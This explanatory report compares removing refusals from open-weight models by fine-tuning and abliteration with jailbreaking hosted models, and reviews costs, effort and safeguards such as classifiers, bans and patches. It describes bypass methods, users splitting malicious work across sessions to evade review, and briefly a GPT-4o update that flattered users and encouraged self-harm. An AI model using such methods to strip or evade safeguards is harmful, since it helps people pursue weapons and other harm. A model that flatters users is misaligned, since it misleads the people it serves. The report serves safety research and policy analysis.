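# Removing refusals from open-weight models compared with jailbreaking hosted models

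## What separates a hosted model from a downloaded one?

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to text. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API) without access to its files. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone may download, run and change. Developers generally train both kinds to refuse requests that they class as harmful, such as help with building a weapon. Users who want answers anyway have to find wording that gets past a hosted model's safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. With a downloaded model, they can alter the files so that the refusals stop. Researchers and developers disagree about how much danger altered downloads add when people can already jailbreak hosted models.

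One request from May 2026 gives an idea of what stands in a user's way on the hosted side. Somebody wanted Claude, the family of models that the American company Anthropic hosts, to help prepare a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus. The experiments would have made the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes what followed. An automatic filter blocked the request. Anthropic found that it had come through an intermediary platform that got round the company's regional restrictions, banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator later came back with fresh identities. (Such research also has legitimate uses in vaccine development. Anthropic said of the scientists in this and four similar cases that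 it could not assert that they meant harm, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* records.)

If the same person types the same request into a local copy, an open-weight model on hardware they own or rent, no filter screens the request before it reaches the model unless the user has installed one. The developer never learns of the request and has no account to ban. The only other safeguard is whatever tendency to refuse the developer trained into the model's weights, and the user can edit those weights.

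### Weights, safety training and refusals

The files consist mostly of weights, the billions or, in the largest models, trillions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text. The developer sets these numbers through training. In a very long first stage, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and picks up most of its knowledge, including chemistry and programming. In shorter later stages, the developer adjusts the same numbers so that the model behaves as an assistant. These stages include safety training, in which the developer rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, or shows it examples of refusals, until it refuses fairly reliably.

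Refusal training changes what a model will answer but leaves most of its knowledge intact. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), by the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, bases its analysis on this difference between a model's capability, which limits the help it could give, and its disposition, which determines how much of that help a user gets.

Developers choose whether to release a model's weights, and a company can choose differently from one model to the next. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, but *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that the company unveiled its latest edition without the weights, so users could not download and customise the full version.

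### The safeguards around a hosted model

Companies that host their models use other safeguards besides refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of any one does less damage. A harmful request may meet six safeguards, ordered here from the model outwards.

The trained refusal is a hosted model's innermost safeguard. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build phishing pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the operator split the work into small pieces over later sessions.

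The safety classifier comes next. It is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. This filter stopped the chikungunya application. Classifiers can also limit which models a person can use. In another case Singh reports, they kept a researcher planning bird flu experiments from using Anthropic's more capable models, and the researcher continued with weaker ones.

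Account checks and rate limits concern the person more than the request. A company can ask for identification, refuse service in some countries, and cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time, which slows down anyone looking for a jailbreak by trial and error. Some people get around these checks. Anthropic found that Russia-based developers of attack drones had routed their traffic through rented servers to hide their location. It also found that data thieves had used an AI access key stolen from a victim to run further attacks for about three weeks.

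The company can also review stored conversations, which catches misuse that a filter reading one message at a time will miss. A group in northern Yemen split its work on rocket guidance software across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose, but Anthropic's investigators still worked it out. They did not do so in time to prevent a test launch, which seems to have failed.

Providers of hosted models ban some accounts after reviewing their activity. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

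The last difference is patching. A company that learns of a jailbreak or a dangerous fault in its hosted model can retrain the model, adjust a classifier or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every user at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

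### What a download removes

Of these six, a downloaded file carries only the first.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | On a local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present at first; the user can remove them |
| Safety classifier | On the company's servers, beside the model | Absent unless the user chooses to run one |
| Account checks and rate limits | At the company's sign-up page and interface | Absent |
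| Review of stored conversations | In the company's records | Absent; the developer receives no conversations |
| Bans | On the company's accounts | Absent; there is no account |
| Later patches | In the model and filters that the company runs | Only for users who choose to install a new version |

Developers of open-weight models do not dispute this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), writing partly on behalf of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models, conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only protection that still applies after release. When OpenAI published two open-weight models, it acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could train the refusals away and that it would then have no means of adding protections or revoking access. A developer can publish a classifier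 alongside the weights, which is useful to businesses that want one, but as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who holds the model can trivially switch the classifier off.

A developer also cannot recall a downloaded model. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, but it could not have done the same with the larger of its two open-weight models, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can ask hosting sites to take a model down, but existing copies keep working and users can share them directly.

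They also note, though the table does not show it, that many people use open-weight models through commercial hosting platforms. These platforms know which models they are running, so they could cooperate with the developer on some monitoring. Open weights therefore let users escape supervision, but not every user does. The cases that matter here are those in which the user does. In one, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform ran on local models on its operator's own premises, so the ban ended Claude's help with the design without stopping the surveillance.

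### Altering a model and jailbreaking one

Someone who has downloaded a model can change its behaviour by training it further on examples they choose. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* describes a harmless case. Nous Research, a laboratory in Texas, downloaded a Qwen model that avoided or slanted answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. It trained the model on about 52.8 million more tokens (fragments of words), a tiny amount compared with the original training. Answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, and the model kept its ability to carry out tasks, though these results come from the company's own test of its product. The same method can be used on refusals, but political evasion may be easier to remove than a refusal to discuss nerve agents.

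Further training of this kind is called fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) uses the term anti-refusal training for fine-tuning meant to stop a model refusing. Another method, abliteration, needs no retraining. It deletes from the weights the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that is strong when the model is about to refuse. Both methods are forms of refusal removal, a lasting change to the weights, and a model published after refusal removal is called an uncensored model. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot test, two models without their safety training answered 89% and 100% of the harmful test requests. This share, called the compliance rate, does not measure whether the answers were correct.

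A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block, without changing the model's weights. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. Users have to apply the jailbreak again in every conversation, on a system that the company watches and can change. Jailbreaks also spread when people post them online, but the company that has to block them can see those posts too.

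Refusals only have to be removed from a model once. After that, the altered file behaves the same way for everyone who copies it, for as long as they keep it. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like a developer's. They observe that the groups depend on one another, because an ordinary user doesn't need to learn any technique if a professional team has already removed a model's refusals and put it online. For someone with little skill who wants to misuse a model, the difficulty of removing refusals may matter less than whether somebody else has already done it.

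The two routes overlap in places. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and *Guardrails Under Test* cites work in which ten adversarial examples and a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning were enough to remove the safety behaviour. The altered model normally stays on the company's servers, where the company can delete it. People can also jailbreak a downloaded model without changing its weights, and that jailbreak will keep working because no company can patch their copy.

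### The argument that local copies add little

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework for judging open-weight models around this idea, and they count hosted models among those other tools, along with older technology such as web search.

The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of comparison. When OpenAI released its open-weight models, it compared them with existing open-weight models. On most of its biological tests, at least one of these came close to OpenAI's own model, even after OpenAI had deliberately fine-tuned that model for harm. The argument here rests on a bolder comparison, with hosted models.

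If hosted models can be jailbroken, an unrestricted local copy gives a wrongdoer little that is new. An early version of this argument appears in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), which disputes that closed models are clearly safer. It adds that their developers cannot always cut off access, because models leak, attackers copy them, and some customers run them on their own premises. Later evidence supports a stronger claim, that a wrongdoer willing to take some trouble can already get better help from a jailbroken hosted model than from an uncensored download. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and that the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards. Hosted models are also more capable.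 The institute uses outside data to put the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match hosted ones, at four to eight months. The return of the chikungunya operator suggests that bans do little more than inconvenience a determined wrongdoer.

This only requires hosted safeguards to be weak enough that people who intend harm would gain little by switching to a local copy. Whether they are that weak depends on three quantities.

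- **Effort.** The jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute reports took experts anywhere from ten minutes to more than seven hours, and a novice would presumably need longer. Someone who downloads an uncensored model inherits the effort of whoever made it, but still has to find the hardware to run it.
- **Ability of the resulting model.** An easy route to a model that gives poor answers is worth little to a wrongdoer. The capability lag counts against the local copy, and so does any damage that refusal removal does to the model.
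- **The chance of being stopped.** A jailbreak gets the user an answer, but a long project needs many answers, and on a hosted model each of them passes through an account that the company can review and close.

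## Why can refusals be removed from a downloaded model, and how much effort does it take?

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so somebody who wants to remove the refusals doesn't have to teach it about poisons or malware. They only have to undo a small change that the developer made at the end of training. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an estimate that safety behaviour depends on about 3% of a model's weights, and that these are separate from the weights that make it useful.

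### Fine-tuning, the older route

In 2023, researchers found out how thin this layer is by fine-tuning models on a few examples of harmful requests with helpful answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tried this on a small version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI allowed its customers to fine-tune. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and used GPT-4, a stronger model, to grade how harmful the answers were.

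Ten examples were enough to raise the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the training. For Llama 2 the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with fifty. Going from fifty examples to a hundred made no difference. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make these models safe, and the ten-example run on Llama 2 adjusted its weights only five times. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. (Like a compliance rate, the grade does not show that the answers would work.)

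They also fine-tuned both models on harmless data of the kind a business might use, and the refusals still weakened. On one such dataset, the share of answers given the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because these runs were not meant to remove refusals, they are better evidence than the deliberate attacks that refusals are a thin layer.

Fine-tuning removed refusals from the hosted model as easily as from the downloaded one. The researchers told OpenAI their findings before publishing. OpenAI could tighten the checks on its fine-tuning service, but Meta had no similar remedy for downloaded copies of Llama 2.

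Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tested whether refusals could be removed from a large model, since a small one might be easier to change. They used the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) and was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, so they needed only one graphics processor, or GPU. They spent less than $200, including the cost of generating their training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%. The altered one refused five, or 0.6%, and a human annotator read its answers to make sure the automatic count had not missed any refusals. When they added 103 requests about copyright, a subject absent from the training examples, the altered model refused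 only 1.9% of the combined set. The training had evidently removed a general tendency to refuse, not just refusals on the subjects in the examples.

Lermen and his co-authors withheld the altered model, the examples and the exact method, but this did little to slow others down. A year later, *Badllama 3* (2024) put the computing time needed to remove safety training at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. In its experiments, standard fine-tuning methods removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and newer methods cut this to 30 minutes. The smallest Llama 3 took one minute. These figures cover only GPU time and leave out the hours a competent person spent preparing the run, which by then probably cost more than the computing.

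### The refusal direction

Fine-tuning experiments showed that refusals are easy to remove, but not what changed inside the model when they were removed. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues investigated this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). As a model processes a request, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. A direction is a particular pattern across that list, and earlier research had linked directions to sentiment, humour and the language of a text, among other things. Arditi and colleagues compared the numbers produced by harmful requests with those produced by harmless ones, and searched the difference for a direction that controls refusal.

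"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports finding a direction in the model's internal activations that controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their developers used different kinds of safety training, so the pattern was not specific to one company's method.

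Two opposite experiments provide evidence that this direction governs refusal. In the first, researchers suppressed the direction while models answered 100 harmful requests. The models, which normally refuse nearly all such requests, refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Because suppressing the direction might have damaged something refusal depends on, along with much else, the researchers also added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse those too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

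Suppose a model's internal activity consisted of only two numbers, the first for the subject of the request and the second for the strength of the refusal signal. A harmful question about chemistry might produce (5, 8). Setting the second number to zero gives (5, 0), which removes the refusal signal but leaves the information about chemistry intact.

Arditi and colleagues showed mathematically that suppressing the direction while a model runs is equivalent to changing the weights so that they never produce it. Changing the weights this way is called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration" (CTC Sentinel, 2026). Unlike the fine-tuning attacks, it needs no examples of harmful answers, and for a 70-billion-parameter model it cost less than $5 in computing. Scores on most general tests hardly changed, but those scores are not enough to establish how alteration affects a model's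 ability.

The method worked better on some models than on others. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The altered Llama 2 models complied with 4% to 23% when each conversation began with Meta's default safety instructions, and 61% to 80% without them. Anyone running a local copy can leave those instructions out, so the higher figures are more relevant to a determined user.

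Some jailbreaks add a string of apparently meaningless text to the end of a request. Arditi and colleagues found that one such string reduced activity along the refusal direction in a small Qwen model to about the level that harmless requests produce, while random strings of the same length left it high. The jailbreak therefore had an effect like abliteration's, but only for the request it was attached to. They tested only one string on one model, and other jailbreaks may work differently.

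The researchers called their work an "existence proof" and warned that it might not apply to larger models or to the best hosted ones. They also weren't sure what the direction represents. It could represent harm or danger, with refusal following from it. They did not think their work much changed the risks of releasing weights, since anyone could already fine-tune the refusals away.

### More than one direction

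Later work has qualified the finding that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of how safety training holds up across languages, summarises two of the corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal in the same model, so Arditi's team had isolated one of many. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. This second result strengthens the case that refusal is superficial, because it suggests that removing a model's refusals can leave its representation of harm intact.

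Researchers disagree about how much the extra directions matter in practice. According to Young, one group got better results by deleting several directions than by deleting one. Another group found that different refusal directions had nearly the same effect when used to steer a model. A study of a small Llama 3 model found one dominant direction and weaker ones that adjusted it, such as one for role-play. So even if refusal occupies many directions, deleting only the main one could still remove it.

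But a simple deletion sometimes fails. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) suppressed a single direction in ten models and tested each model with 50 harmful requests before and after. Llama 3.3 lost more of its refusals than the other widely used models tested, while Qwen3 lost none. The study used one fixed recipe and did not adapt it to the models on which it failed, so other recipes may still work on Qwen3. The researchers also varied the safety training of one very small model and found that its refusals were most fragile when the training had focused almost entirely on refusing.

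### How long it takes in 2026

By 2026, a person could remove a model's refusals without understanding how the method works. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, carried by the Irish Times, the Financial Times reports using a free software tool to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin.

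The test was a demonstration by journalists, who did not report how many requests the model still refused. Llama 3.3 was also an old model by then, and its refusals had fallen the most in Agnihotri's experiment. The tool's creator told the newspaper that he had removed refusals from Google's much newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, but he was describing his own software.

The biggest change since 2023 is that removing refusals takes less skill. Lermen and his co-authors were researchers who built their own training data. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that stripping out safety features used to take "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person. Neither governments nor developers dispute that safeguards can be removed. UK AISI, the British institute cited earlier for its jailbreaking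 results, writes that they can be "quickly and cheaply removed" from open-weight models, and Google told the newspaper that abliteration is a known technical challenge for all open models.

### Are newer models harder to alter?

The developer of a recent removal method has claimed that deleting a direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. If that were generally true, we could learn little from the ten-minute test about the models that matter most. Young independently tested the claim in November 2026.

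He used several methods to alter ten open-weight models, in five pairs of an older and a newer release from the same developer. Some methods delete one or more refusal directions. The newer method that prompted the study instead searches for changes to the weights that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. Every attempt had the same limit on searching and the same cap on how far the altered model could drift from the original. Young then gave each model 972 harmful requests, and an automatic judge counted the refusals. The table shows the percentage of requests that the original models refused and the percentage still refused after the most successful of the study's main runs.

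| Pair | Older model: original | Older model: altered | Newer model: original | Newer model: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 | 3.9 | 89.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 | 88.3 | 26.6 | 89.3 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 | 83.2 | 3.6 | 84.1 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Small, 2024 and 2025 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 73.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 | 4.7 | 88.5 | 18.0 |

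Every newer model lost most of its refusals to at least one method. Four of the five kept somewhat more than their predecessors, and Gemma 4 kept almost none. Even the increases of seven to thirteen points may be partly due to chance, because when Young repeated the whole process on the smallest pair, the share of refusals typically changed by about nine points, and once by 25.

The developer's claim holds up best for OLMo. Averaged over the direction-deletion methods, Olmo 3.1 kept 37 percentage points more of its refusals than OLMo 2 did, although the two had refused at almost the same rate beforehand. The newer method removed this advantage, so Olmo 3.1 seems to resist direction deletion more than it resists alteration in general. In the larger Qwen pair, by contrast, the newer method lost more of its effect on the newer model than direction deletion did. After direction deletion, Gemma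 4 kept far more of its refusals to write malicious code than Gemma 2 did, but slightly fewer of its other refusals.

Young concludes that resistance depends on the pair of models, the method and the effort allowed, not on a model's generation alone. Young, the study's only author, did not register his plan in advance and altered most of the models only once with each method. Nobody compared the automatic judge's verdicts on altered models with those of human readers. An answer that is not a refusal also doesn't always give the user what they wanted. In the four larger pairs, a second automatic judge classed only about three-quarters of these answers as harmful.

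The remaining refusals are also a poor guide to what a persistent person could achieve, because Young deliberately limited the effort. He tested eight altered versions that other people had published, and four of them refused less often than his own best version of the same model. A published version of Qwen3.8 refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for his best version.

### Very large models

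All of these models are small enough to run on one or a few GPUs. The strongest open-weight models are many times larger, but removing their refusals may still cost little. The best available figure is for Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions evaluated its safety in April 2026, when it was the strongest open-weight language model according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. One of the researchers fine-tuned away its refusals with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. A machine-written summary, *Automated draft from LLL*, adds that refusals fell from 100% to 5% and that the model kept its core capabilities. Both accounts are second-hand. They agree on the cost, but only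 the machine-written summary reports the fall in refusals, so that figure deserves less weight.

If the figures are right, the model was more than ten times the size of the largest Llama 2 and cost roughly two and a half times as much to alter. Ten hours of skilled work is still much more than the ten minutes the Financial Times needed. A method that works on a small model with almost no effort may also fail on a very large one. The forum post *White box attacks on the best open weight model* reports that simple direction-based steering of Kimi K2.5 was very effective against the model's political bias but "significantly less effective" against its refusals. Fine-tuning, the older method, remains available in such cases.

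Sometimes a downloaded model has few refusals to remove. Moonshot AI released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before the release. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards blocked neither offensive operations nor the development of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. A user who wanted that kind of help would not have to alter the model. The finding covers only cyberattacks, and Kimi K3 may refuse more on other subjects.

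### The first person and everyone after

The first person to alter a model spends the minutes, hours and dollars given above, but can spare everyone else that work by sharing a small add-on file instead of the whole model. *Badllama 3* describes an add-on smaller than 100 megabytes that removes the safeguards as soon as someone attaches it to their own copy of Llama 3.

People who download a version that someone else has modified may also get a better result than they could have produced themselves. The eight published versions that Young tested refused 6.4% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 31.5% for the 42 versions he made in his main runs. This gap overstates the difference in skill, because the two groups contain different mixes of models and Young had capped how much his own could change. Still, somebody who knows nothing about refusal directions can choose from the work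 of people who have made many attempts.

Everyone who wants to run an altered model still has to pay for hardware. Going by figures from Lermen and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 35 gigabytes of GPU memory even when heavily compressed, which is more than most home computers have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Forkast puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes. Very few individuals own machines that can hold a model that large in working memory. Everyone else can rent the hardware and pay for as long as they use the model, or settle for a smaller model that answers less well.

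## How hard is it to jailbreak a hosted model?

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a hosted model. They don't need a GPU, since the company supplies the computing, but they need time to find an input that gets past the safeguards. The best measurements of that time come from the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff pose as attackers and test safeguards in partnership with the companies that built them. By December 2025 the institute had jailbroken every system it had tested, though some took much more effort than others.

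### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute illustrates the range with two leading models, which it doesn't name, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. In both tests an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. The first model took ten minutes because an existing public attack still worked. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new attack. The two jailbreaks performed about equally well.

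That is roughly a fortyfold increase in effort, but it comes from only two models, and the institute saw much less progress elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies compared the latest models from different providers. Some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The subject of the request made an even bigger difference. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for requests on biological misuse and about ten minutes for requests on other harmful subjects.

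The UK AI Security Institute attributes these differences mainly to how much work each company has done on its safeguards and where it has chosen to use them. Several companies have built extra monitoring for biology. Biology may also be easier to defend, because a filter can block more without obstructing many legitimate users. Computer security is harder, since people who protect networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The institute found gaps even within one subject, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

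The institute found that more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better. It used attacks collected in a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan, a security company, and compared their average success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A company therefore can't rely on its next model being safer just because it is more capable, and the new model may even be easier to attack if its classifiers haven't improved too.

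The institute's experts broke open-weight models much faster than the best-defended hosted models, but in about the same time as the less well-defended ones. Where a hosted model has weak protections, either overall or on a particular subject, an expert would save little time by using an open-weight model instead.

### What an expert's hours measure

These figures measure how long a skilled person needs to find an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones. It is more useful for comparing two models attacked by the same team than for predicting how long other people would need.

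The institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on the second model, but it did not test any novices. Multiplying the expert's time by a fixed number would not give a novice's time either. On the first model, the expert only had to find and apply a published attack, which many people without special skills could do. Attacking the second model required original work, which many novices might never manage, however long they tried. They would have to wait for someone else to find and share a jailbreak.

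The figures also cover only the time until the attack succeeds, not what it takes to keep using a jailbreak on an account that the company can monitor and ban. The institute cautions that the figures do not show that a novice could follow the answers.

### How safety classifiers raise the cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on what safety classifiers add to trained refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system based on a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, some harmful and some harmless, and the developers train the classifiers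 on them. One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the hosted model writes it, and can cut it off partway. When developers learn of a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

The researchers first tested a prototype by paying people to attack it. They chose ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got them answered. They invited 405 of the 800 people who applied, and about 183 actively participated. An automatic grader counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

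The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports. None contained successful answers to all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report had more than five. Some of the best scores came from exploiting the grading, so those answers were probably less useful than they looked.

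This prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Sharma and colleagues built a second version with a longer list of permitted subjects and smaller, cheaper classifiers. They tested it automatically with thousands of jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The results below are for attempts that used methods absent from the classifiers' training.

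| | Trained refusals only | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | Under 5% |
| Extra refusals of ordinary traffic | None | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | None | 23.7% |

The 86% covers only fairly effective jailbreaks, because the researchers had thrown out every attempt that failed on a model without refusal training. It does not mean that most jailbreaks worked on Claude at the time. There were about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry.

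The researchers also compared the safeguards by taking a random sample of the attempts people had made on the prototype and trying them on models with different protections. About 16% succeeded on a model with no safeguards, and trained refusals reduced this only to 14%. Adding the classifier that checks requests cut it to 2%, and adding the one that checks answers cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore accounted for most of the reduction, even though these attempts came from people who were seriously trying. People had written the attempts to get past classifiers, which may explain why so few produced harmful answers even from the unprotected model.

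Blocking only some of the answers can still be worthwhile when a project has many steps. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker needed a detailed answer at each of ten steps and had a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that their classifiers could greatly reduce the help available for long processes. They call it illustrative because real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent. The calculation also assumes that the attacker has no universal jailbreak, which would raise the chance at every step.

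### The classifiers of 2026

Later attackers did find universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the earlier two-classifier design, with eight target questions and a less severe setting than the prototype's, and then tested three replacements. The first uses a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The second uses a classifier that needs little compute to screen everything and pass suspicious exchanges to a better one. The third uses a probe for the first check. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and it adds almost no compute because the model already produces that activity when it writes its answer.

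The table shows how many serious attacks Anthropic's testing found on each system. An attack counts as serious if it got more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

| System | Queries by attackers | Serious attacks | Attacks that answered all eight | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
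| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final version adds less than 1% to the computing needed, assuming the earlier design added about as much as the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged about one request in 2,000. A company whose classifiers use so little computing and flag so few requests has little reason to leave them off its main products, at least for the subjects it worries about most.

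The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious attack, which took 30 hours to discover. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found three or four with the same number of queries, so finding only one could partly reflect luck. One attack is also too few to show that the final version is stronger than the two systems before it, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

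Although the bounty programme produced no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools. Davies says that the institute's staff also found several attacks while working with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers, and reported them to the company, which then worked to fix them. A bounty programme that ends without a universal jailbreak shows that the system was hard to jailbreak for the people who took part, on the terms they were offered, but a specialist team may still succeed.

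The hours reported in these studies also measure different things. The 1,736 hours are the combined time of everyone who attacked the final version, including those who found nothing. The institute's seven hours are the time one successful search took. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's tests is the time that successful attackers reported spending. The four attacks that answered all eight questions on the earlier design took 27 hours on average, and the one that did so on the single classifier took 100. These are several times the institute's figure, but the attackers, targets and standards of success all differed. It seems safe to conclude that good classifiers increase the time a skilled person needs from minutes to many hours or days.

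### Models released in the second half of 2026

Companies now use classifiers of this kind on their most capable models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it as its first model with "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, the top level on the company's own scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on how it tested the model, describes the safeguards. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model then blocks answers it rates as high-risk. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while the system checks it.

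OpenAI also tried to strengthen the refusals themselves. On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons tend to favor the newer model because, as OpenAI explains in the system card, it built its fixed set of jailbreak tests from attacks designed to beat earlier models.

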